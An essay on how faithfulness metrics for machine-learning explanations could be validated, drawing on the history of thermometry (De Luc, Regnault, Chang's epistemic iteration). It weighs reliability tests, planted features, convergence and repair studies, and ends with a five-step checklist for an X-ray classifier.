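In 1772 the natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers against something like a planted answer. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated what the temperature ought to be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 °C, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which supporters of rival theories of heat denied. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

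In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without a theory of heat, checking only whether those of one type agreed with each other when he varied something that shouldn't matter. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. As Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, this showed that air thermometers were more consistent than the alternatives, not that they were correct.

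Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use that to correct the original. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) traces this process in thermometry. People first noticed that liquids expand roughly in step with sensations of heat, and built devices that showed which of two things was hotter. They then used the devices to correct the sensations, for example by finding that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel cooler.

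Imperfect instruments can also support one another. When Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers all gave about −40 °C, though none of them had a secure foundation. Coherentism is the view that beliefs can justify one another in this way, even if none justifies itself. Chang, whom NYU quotes, values it as a philosophy of progress rather than of justification. His account therefore explains how measurement can improve without a foundation, but it doesn't validate any particular instrument.

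### Repeating the measurement

Regnault's test checks reliability. It rests on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has only one value in a given situation, so if two readings of the same bath differ, at least one is wrong. Tomsett and colleagues rely on the same idea when they say that a valid metric must be reliable.

Applying it to faithfulness requires deciding which choices belong only to the measuring procedure, as the type of glass in a thermometer does. The random seed, the number of samples and the step size are choices of this kind, so if changing one of them changes which explanation scores best, the metric is at fault. Different images are more like different baths, whose temperatures may differ, which is one reason to be careful with Krippendorff's alpha. The fill-in value used for removal is harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues leave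 open whether it belongs to the question or to the measuring procedure. They think the answer may depend on the setting.

A metric that passes every such test can still be wrong. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 °C lower than an air thermometer near 320 °C, so consistency among air thermometers didn't show which gas was more accurate.

### Cases with an agreed answer

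Comparing real explanations with random ones ends the regress because it relies on how the explanations were produced. Chan and colleagues admit a "paradox" here, because they need pairs of explanations that differ in faithfulness while people still dispute how to measure it. The comparison also doesn't test whether a metric ranks two real methods correctly.

Thermometry also suggests that even obvious reference cases need specified conditions. Scientists could rely on the boiling point of water only after they specified the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. The assumption that real explanations score better than random ones needs conditions too. On the soft metrics, random scores beat established methods until Huang and Chan made every method keep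 the same share of the words.

Planted answers go further, since they can show whether a metric ranks good explanations correctly. They assume that the network uses the planted feature, much as De Luc assumed that water warms evenly. Hedström and colleagues say in a footnote that only perfect knowledge of a model gives its true explanation. But testers of metrics are better off than De Luc because they can change the feature and see whether the network responds, or write the network themselves. They still have to assume that the result carries over to larger networks.

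### Agreement among independent metrics

Isaac's best example of convergence is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a fixed amount of substance. Early in the twentieth century, physicists calculated it from the jittering of small particles in a liquid, the charge of the electron, the radiation of hot bodies and the blue color of the sky. These methods relied on different theories but gave similar numbers. Isaac takes this agreement as evidence of a stable feature of the world that doesn't depend on anyone's theory.

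Agreement between methods can't support an assumption they all share. All of these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so on Isaac's argument their agreement supports the number but not that assumption. Most faithfulness metrics assume that changing an input and observing the output shows what mattered. Even if they all agreed, their agreement couldn't support this assumption, so it wouldn't persuade a critic who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal reasoning.

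Isaac also counts a procedure as measurement only if the distances between its values are meaningful, which excludes procedures that only rank things. Comprehensiveness and infidelity have no common unit, so they can agree only on how they rank methods, and rankings can easily match by chance. Two random rankings match one time in six for three methods and one time in 120 for five, so agreement on a longer list is better evidence.

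Poorly validated instruments can still expose a bad one if they fail for different reasons. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured very high temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long an object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. According to NYU's notes, Chang judged that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Agreement between several versions of one removal test doesn't provide the same support, because they can all fail for the same reason.

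Shanklin and colleagues consider convergence the right check when two procedures estimate one agreed quantity. It can't settle a disagreement between procedures that define different quantities.

### Repairing or predicting the model

An explanation of a wrong prediction can help a developer find and remove the model's reliance on a misleading feature. If the repair works, the error disappears, which anyone can verify from the data and the model's predictions. Practical success therefore brings the regress back to something verifiable, and it seems to provide a test that doesn't depend on any theory of faithfulness.

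However, different tasks can favour different explanations. Suppose the toy review is negative, but the model calls it positive because its score of 0.9 is above a threshold of 0.5. One explanation lists phrases a and b, and another lists a and c.

| Phrases named | Score after a developer disables them | Score of a new review that contains only them |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a and c | 0.6 | 0.9 |

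The developer should follow the explanation that names a and b, because only that repair corrects the answer. Someone who uses the named phrases to predict the model's score on other reviews should prefer the one that names a and c, because those phrases reproduce the 0.9. Comprehensiveness ranks the first pair higher and sufficiency ranks the second higher, so each metric passes one practical test and fails the other.

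The metric and the task are expected to agree here because disabling phrases is the same as the comprehensiveness test. Real repairs are more informative because they involve something the metric doesn't do, such as collecting new training data. But they can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A developer may guess the misleading feature without any explanation, or the new data may correct the error even if the developer was wrong about its cause. A correct explanation can also fail to help if nobody knows how to act on it.

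A study would therefore need one group of developers who use the explanation the metric scores higher, a second group who use the one it scores lower, and a third who get no explanation. Only pairs in which exactly one of the two explanations leads to a successful repair help test the metric. If the higher-scoring explanation were the successful one in 65 per cent of these pairs, the study would need about 85 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level.

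### Letting the use fix the meaning

If the use of an explanation determines what it claims, as Shanklin and colleagues propose, the tester does not need to know what faithfulness is in general. This assumes that the use is specific enough to determine the claim, but the credit-denial setting left open how to treat interacting factors.

The same notice can also serve two purposes. Shanklin and colleagues report that lawmakers wanted notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must give reasons are less likely to discriminate, and to tell applicants where they fell short. For discouraging discrimination, the worst error is to leave out a protected characteristic that affected the decision, even if the applicant can't change it. For informing applicants, it is to leave out something they could correct. A metric that suits one purpose may miss the error that matters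 for the other.

Whoever defines "faithful" may also have an interest in the result. A lender that chooses both the explanation method and the definition can choose a definition under which its notices score well. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the specification with its justification, which lets others object.

### How far the comparison with thermometry holds

The thermometers that disagreed in the middle of the scale still put most baths in the same order. When the mercury thermometer read 25, 50 and 75, the water thermometer read 5, 26 and 57. They differed mainly on the distances between temperatures, and the water thermometer reversed the order only in a narrow range just above freezing. Faithfulness metrics often rank explanations in different orders, so they start from a worse position.

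The principle of single value, which holds for the temperature of a bath, is also less secure for faithfulness. The rationale {a} has two readings, and only one is true of the toy model. If faithfulness covers both readings, the metrics may have no single value to converge on.

The other differences between faithfulness metrics and thermometry matter less. Faithfulness has no established theory, but Regnault also chose the air thermometer without one. The metrics have also had little time to develop, as Samek and colleagues' removal test dates from 2015. The Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry in 1776, when even the best thermometers gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, and Regnault published his comparisons 71 years later.

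According to NYU, Chang notes that Regnault's kind of test can't guarantee a clear result, because every type of instrument might fail it, or several types might pass and still disagree. Faithfulness metrics show signs of both problems. Many rank explanation methods inconsistently from image to image, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency each give the same answer every time on the toy review but contradict each other.

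Removal tests have been corrected repeatedly, first by retraining the model, then by disguising the values that replace removed inputs, and then by fine-tuning on random deletions. But researchers judged several of these corrections by whether two versions of the test agreed better. Thermometry had stronger evidence, because instruments built on different principles converged on the same number. Even then, philosophers disagree. Chang denies that such progress means getting closer to the truth, while Isaac thinks that precise convergence does reveal something real.

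### Whether some metrics should be dropped

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics they tested aren't reliable enough for real use. Shanklin and colleagues cite a doubt about whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for some graph networks. Sceptics can argue that an unreliable score is worse than none, because someone without a score at least knows that the explanation is untested.

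Their case is strongest where a metric fails a test that has the same right answer under every interpretation of faithfulness. PGI did not consistently penalise explanations that Barr and colleagues had shuffled among inputs, and a variant of monotonicity gave random explanations its best score.

Defenders can reply that the fault may lie in the metric's settings rather than its formula. If so, anyone who wants to use the metric should have to find settings that pass. Defenders can also say that a metric may work within limits. Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers between 0 and 100 °C, and it was only above that range that he insisted on air thermometers. Similarly, the single-token flip is useless for checking one explanation but can separate real methods from random scores over a whole dataset.

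Tomsett and colleagues want developers to use several metrics and to look for ways to trick them, as the edge detector tricked one in their experiment. Trying to trick a metric is more useful than adding others, because using several untested metrics doesn't test any of them.

Without metrics, people would probably judge explanations by how sensible they look, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. That is a good reason to keep developing metrics, but it doesn't justify keeping a metric that fails a clear case when the tester uses it with the intended settings and for the intended purpose.

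### Which checks would justify trust

No single check is enough, but checks that rest on different assumptions can catch problems the others miss. Suppose a developer wants to know which region of an X-ray led a classifier to a wrong diagnosis so she can remove the cause. She has two explanation methods and needs a metric to choose between them.

1. She states the claim. Here it is that the score for the wrong diagnosis would fall if the region looked as it does in ordinary X-rays. This points to a comprehensiveness-type metric with a realistic fill-in, and rules out sufficiency.
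2. She varies what the claim doesn't mention, such as the seed, the number of samples, the step size and the choice among several realistic fill-ins. The same method should win almost every time.
3. She adds explanations that are worse on any reading, including random scores on the same scale, the heatmap of a different X-ray and the output of an edge detector. The metric should rank them last.
4. She fine-tunes a copy of the classifier to rely on two planted marks, either of which is enough for the diagnosis, and confirms by removing them that it does. The metric should prefer an explanation that covers both marks to an equally large one that covers only one.
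5. She follows the explanations on real errors and records whether the ones the metric prefers lead to more successful repairs, compared with the others and with no explanation.

Steps 2 and 3 take little work but can only rule a metric out. Step 4 tests whether the metric gets a known answer right on a network much like hers, and step 5 tests whether it helps with the job. Steps 4 and 5 rely on different assumptions. The planted marks in step 4 might not resemble the causes of real errors, while a repair in step 5 might succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A metric that passes both tests therefore has better support than one that passes either test twice.

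The first four steps would be enough for a quick look at a few errors. If patients' treatment depended on the repair, the developer would also need the fifth. Passing all five would justify using the metric to rank explanations of this classifier on this kind of X-ray. If the classifier were retrained, she would have to repeat steps 2 and 3, and also step 4 if the training had changed much. If the hospital wanted to use the same explanations to tell patients which findings were enough for a diagnosis, she would have to start again from step 1, because that is a different claim.
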